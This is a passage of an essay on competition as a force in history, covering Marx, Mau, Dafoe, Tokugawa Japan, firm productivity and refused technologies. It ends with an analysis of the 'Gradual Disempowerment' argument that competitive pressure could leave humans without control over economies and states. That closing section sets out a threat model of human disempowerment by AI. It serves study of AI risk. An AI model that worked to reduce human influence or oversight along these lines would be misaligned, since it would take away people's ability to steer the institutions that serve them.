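| | Articles | Price in pence | Sales in shillings | Materials and equipment | Wage | Profit |
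|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| One capitalist uses the new method | 24 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| A rival keeps the old method at the new price | 12 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Everyone uses the new method | 24 | 9 | 18 | 12 | 5 | 1 |

The rivals adopt the new method to avoid a loss, and end up with the profit they started with. Marx says that a "coercive law of competition" forces them to adopt it. Their wishes make little difference. An owner who rejects the new method because he thinks it is too hard on his workers loses a shilling a day on each of them, the same as an owner who is too lazy to change.

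Marx derives these prices from labour time, using a theory of value that few economists now accept. The compulsion doesn't depend on that theory, because any rival who can profitably charge less has the same effect. The rival might have better machines, or only workers who are easier to replace and accept lower pay.

In a later chapter Marx extends the argument from methods to investment. He says a capitalist performs a "deliberate act" when he divides his profit between new investment and his own household. But competition makes the capitalist feel the laws of capitalism as "external coercive laws", so he has to keep enlarging his business to preserve it. Marx describes him as one wheel in a social mechanism.

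Marx did not think competition removed all choice. He describes wealthy capitalists who had learned to enjoy spending and felt torn between investing and living well. He even thought some display of wealth was good for business because it helped a capitalist get credit. Ford's return to the costlier way of making its tapes suggests that a large firm can have considerable room to make unprofitable choices.

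The argument assumes less about human nature than Cohen's does. It holds even if only one capitalist wants a higher profit and the rest are content with what they have.

### Mau's version without the productive forces

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau builds a theory of capitalism around this kind of pressure in *Mute Compulsion* (2019), a doctoral thesis that he later turned into a book. The title comes from Marx's phrase "the mute compulsion of economic relations". Mau argues that writers on power usually recognise only violence, which acts on the body, and ideology, which shapes how people think. He adds economic power, which works by changing the conditions under which people can make a living. A worker without land or tools has to find an employer even if nobody threatens her and she thinks the system is unjust. *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike* (2023),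 Jacobin's introduction to the book, quotes Mau's explanation that this works because "the worker wants to live".

Mau thinks capitalists are subject to economic power too, because each of them has to react to prices that other producers set. But he does not think they are as unfree as workers. Capitalists go to market to make a profit, while workers go there to survive, and once a worker is hired, the capitalist gives the orders.

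Mau separates the power of owners over workers from the pressure of owners on each other by imagining a society that has only the first. A ruling class owns all the land and tools but divides them into estates that produce for their own use, not for sale. Workers must still work for some estate, and the estates compete for them by offering better hours or housing. No estate has to match another's prices, because none sells anything. Class rule can therefore exist without market competition, but Mau thinks capitalist market competition depends on class rule.

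The imaginary estates also show that the effects of competition depend on what is being competed for. Estates that compete for workers have to treat them better, while firms that compete for customers have to produce more cheaply, which may mean treating workers worse. Mau similarly writes that competition carries out the laws of capital but does not create them. On his reading, Marx still explained capitalism by competition in 1847 and changed his mind in the notebooks of 1857–58.

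Mau rejects the primacy of the productive forces. He grants that Marx believed in it in the 1840s and 1850s, when he wrote *The Poverty of Philosophy* and the 1859 Preface, but thinks Marx abandoned it while working on the manuscripts of 1861–63, though traces remain in later writings. Mau objects that the doctrine explains economic relations by a technological drive running through all of history, and so hides the struggles over power that produced those relations.

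Mau thinks new techniques largely result from capitalist relations. Employers keep reorganising production under pressure from competitors and workers, and he thinks they tend to adopt methods that suit only the pursuit of profit. He gives industrial farming and modern freight logistics as examples. His view is nearly the opposite of Cohen's hope that people could abolish profit and keep the machines.

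The Soviet Union is a problem for the stronger part of this claim. Its government had abolished private profit in industry, but in 1929 it made an agreement with Ford and then ran American-style assembly lines at a new car factory in Gorky. So at least some methods that arose under capitalist competition were useful to a state with no capitalists, perhaps because it was competing with other states.

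Another doubt is whether large firms still face enough competition. Lenin and the economist Rudolf Hilferding believed that by the early twentieth century a few monopolies and banks had largely replaced competition. If so, the pressure Marx described would have faded. Mau answers that a firm with no rival in its own industry still competes with other industries, and that large corporations have divided their management into units that compete with each other internally. He adds that privatisation and world trade have intensified competition since the 1970s. Mau's answer defends the theory for capitalism as it now exists, but he says explicitly that he is not explaining how capitalism began.

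### Dafoe's conditions

Dafoe has tried to explain a longer stretch of history by adding war to economic competition. He calls his theory military-economic adaptationism, and proposed it in 2015. It has three conditions:

1. Groups compete with each other, economically or militarily, and the competition is intense and lasts a long time.
2. New technology makes new ways of organising life and work possible.
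3. Some of these arrangements give an advantage to the groups that adopt them.

If all three hold, Dafoe expects the advantageous arrangements to spread. Groups that adopt them grow, and other groups copy the adopters or lose resources to them. Over time, societies become adapted to the competition, whether or not this is good for the people in them. A lasting trend appears only if competition keeps favouring the same trait.

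From the French Revolution to the Second World War, a state that could put more men in the field usually had an advantage, and most of the larger European states adopted conscription. After 1945, nuclear weapons and complicated equipment made numbers less important, and Britain, the United States and France all eventually stopped conscripting. The trend reversed even though states were still rivals, because what gave them an advantage had changed.

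Before Dafoe, Bertram and Carling had used selection among rival societies to defend historical materialism. In Dafoe's account, competition rewards whatever helps a group win, not necessarily the growth of productive forces. That could be a larger harvest, a better tax office or a more obedient army.

Critics of determinism like to quote the historian Lynn White, who wrote in 1962 that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explained the theory by replying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He said that many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one of them uses it to gain an advantage, the pressure eventually reaches the others.

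Dafoe describes several levels of selection. Two people can decide what to build, but for their invention to spread everywhere, they need money and other groups must not oppose it too strongly. A whole society has to keep its resources and survive its neighbours. In his thesis, he also placed the natural environment above war and trade, since a society might defeat all its rivals and still ruin the land that feeds it.

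This makes determinism a matter of degree. Culture and taste can decide a choice that has little effect on wealth or war. When the effect is large, a group can still choose, but it may not last long if it chooses badly. Dafoe therefore treats both determinism and social constructivism, which explains technology by the interests and decisions of particular people, as special cases of one theory of selection.

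He uses farming as an example of a trend that probably did not serve the people who lived through it, citing evidence that the typical person's health and welfare declined after agriculture began. Farming could spread anyway, because an acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of wild land, and farmers came to outnumber foragers. Cohen would have trouble explaining this change, because he expected people to adopt new methods to make their lives easier.

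### Why close study finds choice

Dafoe observed that scholars who study technology up close, through interviews and archives, usually conclude that people's decisions shaped it, while those who compare whole societies over centuries usually find a pattern that nobody chose. He thinks both groups are often right about what they observe. For example, a historian may find no war in the records of a town or firm for a given decade, although hardly any society escaped war over several centuries.

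To explain why the large pattern deserves attention, he imagines scientists who study waves. Some have found that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown rocks do. A lone observer has noticed that water everywhere is highest when the Moon is overhead. The wind and rock researchers would be wrong to dismiss this "Moon determinism" just because nobody can yet say how the Moon moves water.

Cohen used a similar defence when Elster asked him for a mechanism. Knowing the mechanism also improves predictions of real tides. High water usually comes twice a day, once when the Moon is on the far side of the Earth, and in many ports it arrives hours after the Moon has passed. Someone who knew only the pattern in Dafoe's story would get both facts wrong. Predicting them takes a theory of gravity and a good deal of knowledge about each coast's shape.

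Road traffic is a more familiar example of the two scales. A driver may leave home at 7.40 because of her daughter's school or an early meeting. She has made a real decision, but traffic on the bridge still peaks at about eight every weekday. If the city adds a lane, people who used to avoid the road begin to use it, and it may eventually be nearly as slow as before. Dafoe thinks history often works this way, with the system counteracting people's efforts.

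His evidence for large patterns is uneven. He mentions the quick recovery of West Germany and Japan after the Second World War, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, and long-term increases in the speed of transport, the height of buildings and the energy that civilisations use. Competition between societies may not be needed to explain some of these trends. People rarely forget how to build a fast vehicle, so the top speed would tend to rise even in a peaceful world, and people often put up tall buildings more for prestige than for any advantage in trade or war.

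Dafoe also suspects that scholars exaggerate how easily technology could have taken another path. He thinks the actual path was often the likely one because of its costs and benefits, even if someone had invested early in an alternative. In his AI example, researchers understood the main method for training neural networks, programs that learn from data, long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. Once they were, any graduate student could have tried it. This argument works best where many people can experiment cheaply, and less well for a project such as numerical control, which at first depended on Air Force money.

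### Japan and the gun

Dafoe uses Japan as an example of a society that deliberately turned away from what competition favours. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who came to power in 1603, presided over about 250 years of peace in a society with samurai at the top. In Dafoe's account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology.

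In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He said he would return for an answer with more ships. The shogunate signed a treaty in 1854 and fell about fourteen years later. The Meiji government that replaced it, ruling in the emperor's name, sent people abroad to learn Western industry and ended the privileges of the samurai within a decade. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had made a real choice, but that it could last only as long as the Western powers left them alone.

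The part about guns is mostly wrong. Dafoe was more careful in 2015, claiming only that the regime had largely eliminated firearms. The stronger claim resembles the one in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a popular book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), by the historian David Howell, describes a countryside in which farmers commonly kept guns, under official regulation, to protect their crops from wild boar and deer. Samurai still practised gunnery, and smiths still made matchlocks, the kind of gun that Portuguese traders had brought in 1543.

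The Japanese did stop competing to improve their guns, because after 1615 they had almost nobody to fight, while European armies moved on to better firearms. This supports Dafoe's theory at least as well as his own version of the history does, because military technology stagnated when military competition stopped. Ships are a better example of a deliberate ban. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade the domains, the territories of Japan's regional lords, to build large ships, and it lifted the ban within months of Perry's first visit.

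Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that geography also mattered, because the sea made Japan hard to invade, while a country on the Asian steppe could not have neglected its weapons for so long. Dafoe agreed that the case is unusually clean, and said that in most other cases people have already absorbed the outside pressure or are imitating societies they admire. A case chosen for its clarity can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it operates.

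Even in Japan, the pressure began before Perry arrived. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials, who tried to learn from it. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western artillery drill near Edo, now Tokyo. In 1842 the shogunate softened its order to drive off foreign ships, and by 1850 the domain of Saga had built a furnace for casting iron cannon.

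Competition inside Japan also helped bring down the shogun's regime, because some of its own subjects adapted faster than it did. Foreign warships shelled the coasts of two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, in 1863 and 1864. Both domains then bought modern Western weapons, and Chōshū used them to beat back the shogun's army in 1866. The two domains went on to lead the revolution of 1868.

Competition left Japan's new rulers with many choices. They needed a modern army, but they could choose whose army to copy, and they changed from the French model to the German one in the 1880s. The threat from steamships did not require them to restore the emperor either.

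### Expecting competition and believing in it

Most governments and firms adapt in advance to the competitive tests they expect, rather than waiting to be defeated. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation, evidently Walter Vincenti, who borrowed it from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Aircraft designers test models in a wind tunnel, which reproduces enough of the conditions of flight to rule out bad wings without building each one and seeing whether the aeroplane crashes. A company does much the same when it drops a product after studying its competitors' prices.

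Dafoe admits that this creates a difficulty for his theory. If people change before any competitor harms them, an observer sees only their decisions and their reasons, and could equally well attribute the change to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. A government that arms because a neighbour would otherwise attack behaves like one that arms because it wrongly believes a neighbour would attack.

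Beliefs about a rival can be badly wrong, as American policy in the late 1950s shows. Many politicians and officials believed in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a handful of such missiles ready. The United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The two countries were rivals, but the gap that politicians had used to justify the build-up did not exist. The Soviet Union later built a large missile force of its own, so the mistaken belief may have helped to create the competition it described.

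Researchers can test whether competition forced a change, though no test is decisive. They can look at what happened to comparable groups that refused to change, as we can do with Marx's figures for the rival who keeps the old method. They can also check whether behaviour changes when the threat does. A firm that keeps cutting costs at the same pace after its main rival closes was probably not cutting them because of that rival.

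Dafoe's critics also object on moral grounds. Wiblin, putting their case, asked whether constructivists were reacting to people who adopted harmful technologies and excused themselves by saying that competitive pressure left them no choice. On this view, the belief in competition serves as an excuse, and scholars who describe competition as a law of history help make that excuse convincing. Dafoe said that critics now make this argument about AI too, claiming that treating advanced AI as certain to arrive discourages citizens from imagining anything else.

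He replied that people who want to influence history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will spend their effort where the system cancels it out. His reply is harder to accept because he has a stake in the matter, as he now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies racing to build advanced AI. But he was working on this theory in the early 2010s, long before he joined the company, and whether a view is true does not depend on who holds it.

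The theory and the objection can both be right, because a leader can use a real threat as an excuse. In February 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or be crushed. Germany invaded ten years later. Stalin had roughly foreseen a real danger, but that does not mean the danger required everything he did in its name. The forced collectivisation of farms, for example, led to a famine that killed millions and weakened the country he said he was protecting.

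The claim that competition left no choice is a factual claim about a particular case, and it is sometimes false. Ford, for example, could not truthfully have said that competition left it no choice about its tapes.

Wiblin also doubted that the theory fits a country such as Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not plan its cities to prevent an invasion. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a great deal, but answered with a case from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electricity supply. Britain long relied on many small local power companies, which suited its attachment to local government, but gave them up for a national grid when the cost became excessive in wartime. Dafoe placed the change in the Second World War, but the First World War is the relevant one, since Parliament created the board that built the grid in 1926. The example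 is still useful because a war had shown peacetime politicians how expensive the old system was, even though nobody had invaded Britain.

### How rivalry shapes states

*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) applies this reasoning to how states are organised internally. In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from each other. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states under anarchy copy the successful ones and so become alike in some respects, but he left their internal politics out of his theory. *Anarchy as Architect* argues that technology affects which internal structures are competitive, and that rivalry pushes states towards those structures.

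European history offers some support. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He argued that rulers trying to win wars built tax offices, censuses and permanent administrations to pay for them, without intending to create the modern state, and that these institutions outlasted the wars.

Mass armies may also have changed the relation between rulers and citizens. When weapons were cheap and battles needed millions of soldiers, governments had reason to keep ordinary people loyal, healthy and literate. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners for a wider franchise used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Scheve and Stasavage (2010) found that the countries that mobilised most heavily for the First World War also raised taxes on the rich the most.

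But military rivalry does not explain every extension of the vote, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a great war to fight. People also kept their rights after mass armies disappeared. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States in the early 1970s, and neither then took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. Perhaps both countries still needed them as workers and taxpayers, or perhaps people who have the vote can defend it after the military reason for granting it has gone.

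## How strong competition has to be

Competition can push a whole society in one direction only if it outweighs everything else that decides which groups grow and which shrink. For selection to work, groups must differ in some practice and keep it long enough for it to matter, and groups with the practice must grow faster than those without it. These conditions can be measured, so we can estimate how strong competition has to be.

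### How long displacement takes

Suppose that firms with 10 percent of an industry's sales adopt a better way of managing their stock. Their sales then grow by 5 percent a year, while the other firms' sales grow by 3 percent. When will the adopters have 90 percent of the industry's sales?

The easiest way to calculate this is with odds, meaning the adopters' sales divided by everyone else's. The odds start at 10/90, or 1/9, and have to reach 90/10, or 9, which is 81 times as high. Each year they rise by a factor of 1.05/1.03. The number of years is therefore the logarithm of 81 divided by the gap between the logarithms of the two growth factors:

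years = ln 81 ÷ (ln 1.05 − ln 1.03) = 4.394 ÷ 0.01923 ≈ 228

| Adopters' growth per year | Others' growth per year | Years from 10% to 90% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3% | 907 |
| 5% | 3% | 228 |
| 10% | 3% | 67 |
| 40% | 10% | 18 |

If firms that adopt the new method grow 5 percent a year and firms that reject it grow 3 percent, an owner who rejects it has little to fear. His share of the market falls, but his sales grow every year, so he could refuse on principle for his whole career and hand on a bigger business than he started with. After a century, the firms that refused still make 57 percent of all sales.

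Firms also have to keep using the new method. Suppose that each year firms with 2 percent of the adopters' sales go back to the old method, perhaps because new managers dislike the new one. Sales under the new method then grow by only 2.9 percent a year (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029), so its share of total sales falls even though it is better.

Luck can hide a small advantage too. Suppose chance typically raises or lowers each firm's growth by about 20 percentage points a year. With a small advantage, one adopter's expected lead over one firm that refused takes more than 200 years to match the lead that luck alone would typically give one of them. If the adopter grows 40 percent a year and the other firm 10 percent, it takes less than two years. Luck averages out across thousands of firms, but much less across a few dozen states.

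### Copying is faster

A practice can spread much faster if firms copy it. If one in five of the firms that don't yet use the new stock system copies it each year, the share of firms using it rises from 10 to 90 percent in about ten years, even if the system doesn't help any firm grow.

Copying is a weak form of selection because people copy whoever has prestige, or whatever most of their neighbours already do, as well as whatever works. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Bagg (2017) distinguishes practices that spread because the group that has them expands from practices that spread because outsiders adopt them. He accepts for the sake of argument that every social practice is an adaptation to something, but doubts that this helps social scientists much, because a practice can spread in so many ways that it is hard to tell which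 one mattered.

Bagg's objection works well against loose appeals to competition. It is weaker where someone can name the rivals and measure the difference in their growth, and Bagg treats the market as an unusually well understood kind of selection. The two ways of spreading also work together. Marx's mill owners copied the new machine quickly because they would otherwise have lost money at once, and they could have waited if the loss had been many years away.

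### Why inefficient firms survive

Economists have measured how well markets weed out inefficient producers. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2011) surveys this research and reports large, lasting gaps in productivity between businesses. In American manufacturing, the plant that is more productive than 90 percent of its industry makes, on average, 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant that is more productive than only 10 percent. Some of these industries are as narrow as saw blades. According to Syverson's lecture slides, *Productivity and Reallocation* (2024), researchers have found such gaps in every country, industry and period they have examined.

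If the weaker plant just breaks even, and both plants face the same prices, the stronger one spends only 52 cents to earn a dollar. From Marx's example, we would expect the weaker plant to copy the stronger one or close before long. Since the gaps last, either the penalty for being inefficient is mild or the measurements are flawed.

Most data record a plant's revenue rather than its output, and efficient plants often charge less, so their revenue understates their efficiency. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, looked at industries that report prices and quantities separately. It concluded that earlier studies had confused the effect of efficiency on a plant's survival with the effect of demand for its products, and had understated both. Selection for efficiency is therefore stronger than the earlier estimates implied, but a plant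 with loyal customers can survive despite poor methods.

Concrete begins to set soon after mixing, so distance protects plants from all but nearby competitors. In a 2004 study of American ready-mixed concrete, Syverson found that plants were more productive on average, and differed less in productivity, in areas with denser construction, where customers had more suppliers to choose from. The product was the same everywhere, so this is good evidence that productivity gaps between plants depend on how hard it is to escape competition. A comparison of countries also supports this. In *The Micro and Macro Productivity of Nations*, Ayerst, Nguyen and Restuccia (2025) found that firms in poorer countries differ more in productivity, largely because more unproductive firms stay in business, and that those countries' markets are also more distorted.

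Selection also requires better firms to grow faster, and often they don't. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) uses company tax records and finds that investment in buildings and equipment rises with output per worker only up to a point. The most productive firms expand more slowly than those in the middle, perhaps because their owners are content with their size or because the firms already have the equipment they need. Industries where productivity gaps between firms widened also grew more slowly.

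Current productivity can also be a poor guide to which firms ought to grow. Kilic and Tuzel (2026) studied listed companies that seemed to be investing too much for the output they produced, and found that these investments often succeeded. A market that funded only the firms that looked best at the time would not have funded these companies. Some of what looks like weak selection may therefore be patience on the part of investors, but this can hardly explain why a plant stays at the bottom of its industry for decades.

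### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

Competition between states is harder to measure, because there are few of them and they seldom disappear. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) instead measures how quickly countries adopt new technology, which happens more often. It covers twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Countries adopted technology faster when power was spread across several states than when a few states held most of it.

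Milner and Solstad's explanation begins with resistance at home. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and each new technology threatens someone who profits from the old one. Established industries ask the government for monopolies, import bans or prohibitive safety rules. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how widely technologies spread. A government usually gives in to this lobbying unless it has more to fear from foreign rivals. When power is less concentrated among states, more governments fear rivals at the same time, so technologies spread in worldwide waves.

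The study is broader than any single case study, but it has less independent evidence than its 90,000 observations suggest, because the concentration of world power is the same for every country in a given year and has changed greatly only a few times since 1820. Some of those changes came with world wars, which affected technology in many other ways. Milner and Solstad say that shifts in concentration have a "temporally causal" effect on technology adoption, and also find that governments promoted technology when they worried about rivals. That makes coincidence less likely but does not rule it out.

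Families in Western Europe bought cars, telephones and televisions in the 1950s and 1960s because they wanted them, while American troops protected their countries. Rivalry between states may have sped up the arrival of these technologies, but they would have arrived without it.

### City-states and very small states

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1994) applied selection to forms of government in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*. His account starts in the early fourteenth century, when three kinds of government competed for the profits of long-distance trade in Europe. Sovereign states had one ruler and fixed borders. City-states such as Venice had borders but often no clear authority inside them. City-leagues such as the Hanseatic League, an association of north German trading towns, had neither borders nor a clear authority. The city-states and city-leagues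 did very well at first, but Spruyt says that sovereign states had displaced them by about 1650.

He attributes this to the ruler's ability to hold people to agreements. A king could impose one coinage and one set of weights, make everyone pay for common defence, and sign treaties that bound his subjects. A king negotiating with a city-league could not be sure that it spoke for all its towns, or that they would keep the bargain. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with other sovereign states. Some towns and lords defected to states, and others copied the way states were organised, so a form of government could disappear without anyone conquering it.

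Spruyt warns against inferring from what an institution does that it had to arise, a mistake that Elster found in Marxist explanations. To avoid this, he lists the alternatives that people actually had and looks at which they chose. He claims only that the sovereign state beat the city-league and the city-state, not that it was the best possible form.

The survival of very small states is a problem for this argument. Venice remained a republic until 1797. About fifty German cities governed themselves until 1803, when all but six lost their independence. They had survived for a century and a half after Spruyt's date, largely because the laws of the Holy Roman Empire and rivalry between larger neighbours protected them. Once Napoleon had upset that order, their independence ended within a few years.

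Liechtenstein still exists, with about 40,000 people, and has had no army since 1868. Spruyt's theory can partly accommodate it, since the theory is about a state's form of government, not its size, and Liechtenstein is a sovereign state with fixed borders. But it is strong evidence against the idea that states survive by being good at war. Survival has also become easier for weak states. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states often died by conquest before 1945 and very rarely afterwards. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Membership of the United Nations grew from 51 states to 193, mostly because colonial rule ended, and many of the new members could not have defended themselves against a determined neighbour.

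### Technologies that people refused

If competition were always strong, nobody could turn down a useful technology for long. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. He said he had collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed checking. People may have resisted a real advantage in such cases, or the advantage may have been small.

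Several of the weapons on his list offered little. In the 1950s the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but no military target needs one that large. "Death dust", radioactive material for poisoning an area, was largely redundant once ordinary nuclear weapons existed. Missiles did the job of the nuclear-powered bomber without carrying a reactor over friendly territory. Maas says that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the treaty that banned the practice. It had never been clear how much extra rain the flights produced.

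Maas's electric car example is doubtful for a similar reason. He says that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and lost it because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. But by 1912 a petrol car could cost $650 and an electric roadster $1,750, and the petrol car went further. Carmakers returned to electric cars when batteries improved, which suggests that petrol's advantage had changed more than buyers' tastes.

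English sawmills are a better example of weak competition. According to Maas, investors avoided mechanised mills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The mills had a real advantage and nobody had decided that England was better off without them, but competition was too weak to correct the mistake. The flying shuttle, which let one weaver make wide cloth, was delayed for a different reason. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years, and competition couldn't have spread it earlier because apparently nobody had thought of it.

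Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence of restraint, because the advantage they give is hard to deny. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. But many of the countries that gave up chose to do so when an ally or a safer neighbourhood had made it less dangerous to go without the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, and the United States pressed both to stop. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as the Cold War ended and the threats on its borders receded.

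Maas objects that hindsight makes this kind of sorting too easy. Few people remember technologies that nobody built, and when a state drops one because of the risks, later writers tend to assume that it would never have worked. The warning is fair, and he gives cases where political infighting seems to have mattered more than feasibility, such as OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network. But he also says that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development without profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In the first two situations, few rivals gain anything in the short run, so holding back means giving up little. He thinks these features are weaker or absent for AI.

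### Societies that took different paths

In another essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas asks whether societies before the industrial revolution can tell us anything about technological choice. Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, ruled a complex and unequal society without writing. Navigators in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, learned the patterns of ocean swells from charts made of sticks. Maas argues that we can't ignore such cases on the grounds that the societies weren't properly technological, because every definition he tries either leaves out impressive societies or assumes what it should prove. He adds that stone survives better than wood, which burns, so the surviving record makes civilisations look more alike than they were.

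The automation company Mechanize takes the opposite view, that distant civilisations independently developed metalworking, writing and bureaucratic states because a problem often has only one efficient solution. Drago (2025) quotes this view in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, and objects that many societies never invented some of these technologies.

The wheel shows why both sides can cite the same history. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a chapter of a history textbook, notes that societies in Mesoamerica and the Andes did not use wheels before 1492, and that Mesoamerica had no large animals such as horses or oxen. Mesoamerican potters made small clay animals on wheels, so people there knew the principle. A cart is much less useful without an animal to pull it, which suggests that wheels offered a weak advantage. Maas denies that local resources explain all such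 differences, and the wheelbarrow supports him, since a person can push one. But for more than ten thousand years, no rival with carts or cavalry could reach the Americas, so societies there could do without wheels whether or not wheels would have helped them.

### When selection stops

A monopolist can keep an inefficient method because he likes it, or because it gives him more control over his workers, and the customers pay for it. Selection can also slow down before anyone has a monopoly. *The Granular Drag on Growth* (Llavador Peralt, 2025) uses data from Sweden, the United States and other European countries and finds that expected productivity growth is slower in industries where a few firms have most of the sales. When the largest firms already have most of the business, less of it can move from worse firms to better ones. Similarly, the adopters in the stock-keeping example gain almost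 half a percentage point of market share a year when they have half the market, but less than a fifth of a point when they have 90 percent.

Protection leaves rivals in place but stops them from doing harm. Tariffs and subsidies protect firms, distance protects a concrete plant, and alliances protect small states. But protection often moves competition to a higher level. An industry behind a tariff doesn't have to match foreign factories, but if its high costs make the country poorer, the government may fall behind other governments.

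An enforceable agreement can stop a race that none of the competitors wants. Marx reports in *Capital* that in 1863 twenty-six pottery firms, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a law to limit working hours because competition prevented them from reducing children's hours voluntarily. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the next year. The law worked because it bound every pottery, including those that had not signed the petition.

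States have no parliament above them, so they have to enforce agreements on each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from importing those gases from countries that stayed outside. This reduced the advantage of refusing to join, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, had no comparable penalty. It held for more than a decade because warships are hard to hide and every party saved money. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. None of the other powers was willing to make it stay, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

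## The argument that competition will displace humans

Arguments that AI will disempower people usually assume that no agreement will restrain competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the best-known version, argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### Six claims and four premises

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which something gives people what they want, whether it is a piece of software or a whole economy. They make six claims:

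1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will make it easier to chase those rewards.
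5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The third claim is conditional, and the six claims include no explanation of why economies and states would come to rely less on people. Elsewhere, Kulveit and colleagues attribute this shift mostly to competition. In their summary, they write of the pressure to reduce human involvement: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." With this step added, the argument has four premises.

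1. Substitution: AI becomes a better substitute for people in nearly every function.
2. Selection: firms and states that hand more work and authority to AI outcompete those that hand over less.
3. Lost leverage: institutions have served people largely because they needed them, and that need ends.
4. Reinforcement: losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse.

### Whether AI can replace people in nearly everything

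Machines have replaced workers for centuries without making human labor unnecessary, because each machine did a narrow task and people moved on to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could do those tasks too. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do, and AI systems increasingly work that out as well. A firm can also copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train.

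Some substitution began soon after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance marketplace Upwork and found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as copy-editing, got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less.

There is also evidence that displacement has limits. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five years. In 2025 American programmes offered a record number of radiology training places. Software now reads many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, but a year later it began hiring people again because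 quality had suffered.

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published a broader test, the Remote Labor Index. They gave AI agents 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. Agents have improved quickly since then, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of what agents cannot do.

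Rising pay would not refute the premise either. An audit might take nine hours of reading and one of judgement. If software takes over the reading, an auditor can finish ten audits in the time one used to take, and her judgement becomes more valuable because every audit still needs it. If software can later do the judging too, an hour of her work is worth no more than the computing that replaces it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

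People may also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents acting alone. If relying on the assistants distorts the beliefs or values of the people in these teams, and the teams still win because they are faster, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody on the team really holds. Chess had a similar stage. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain little from a human partner.

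### Whether firms that hand over authority win

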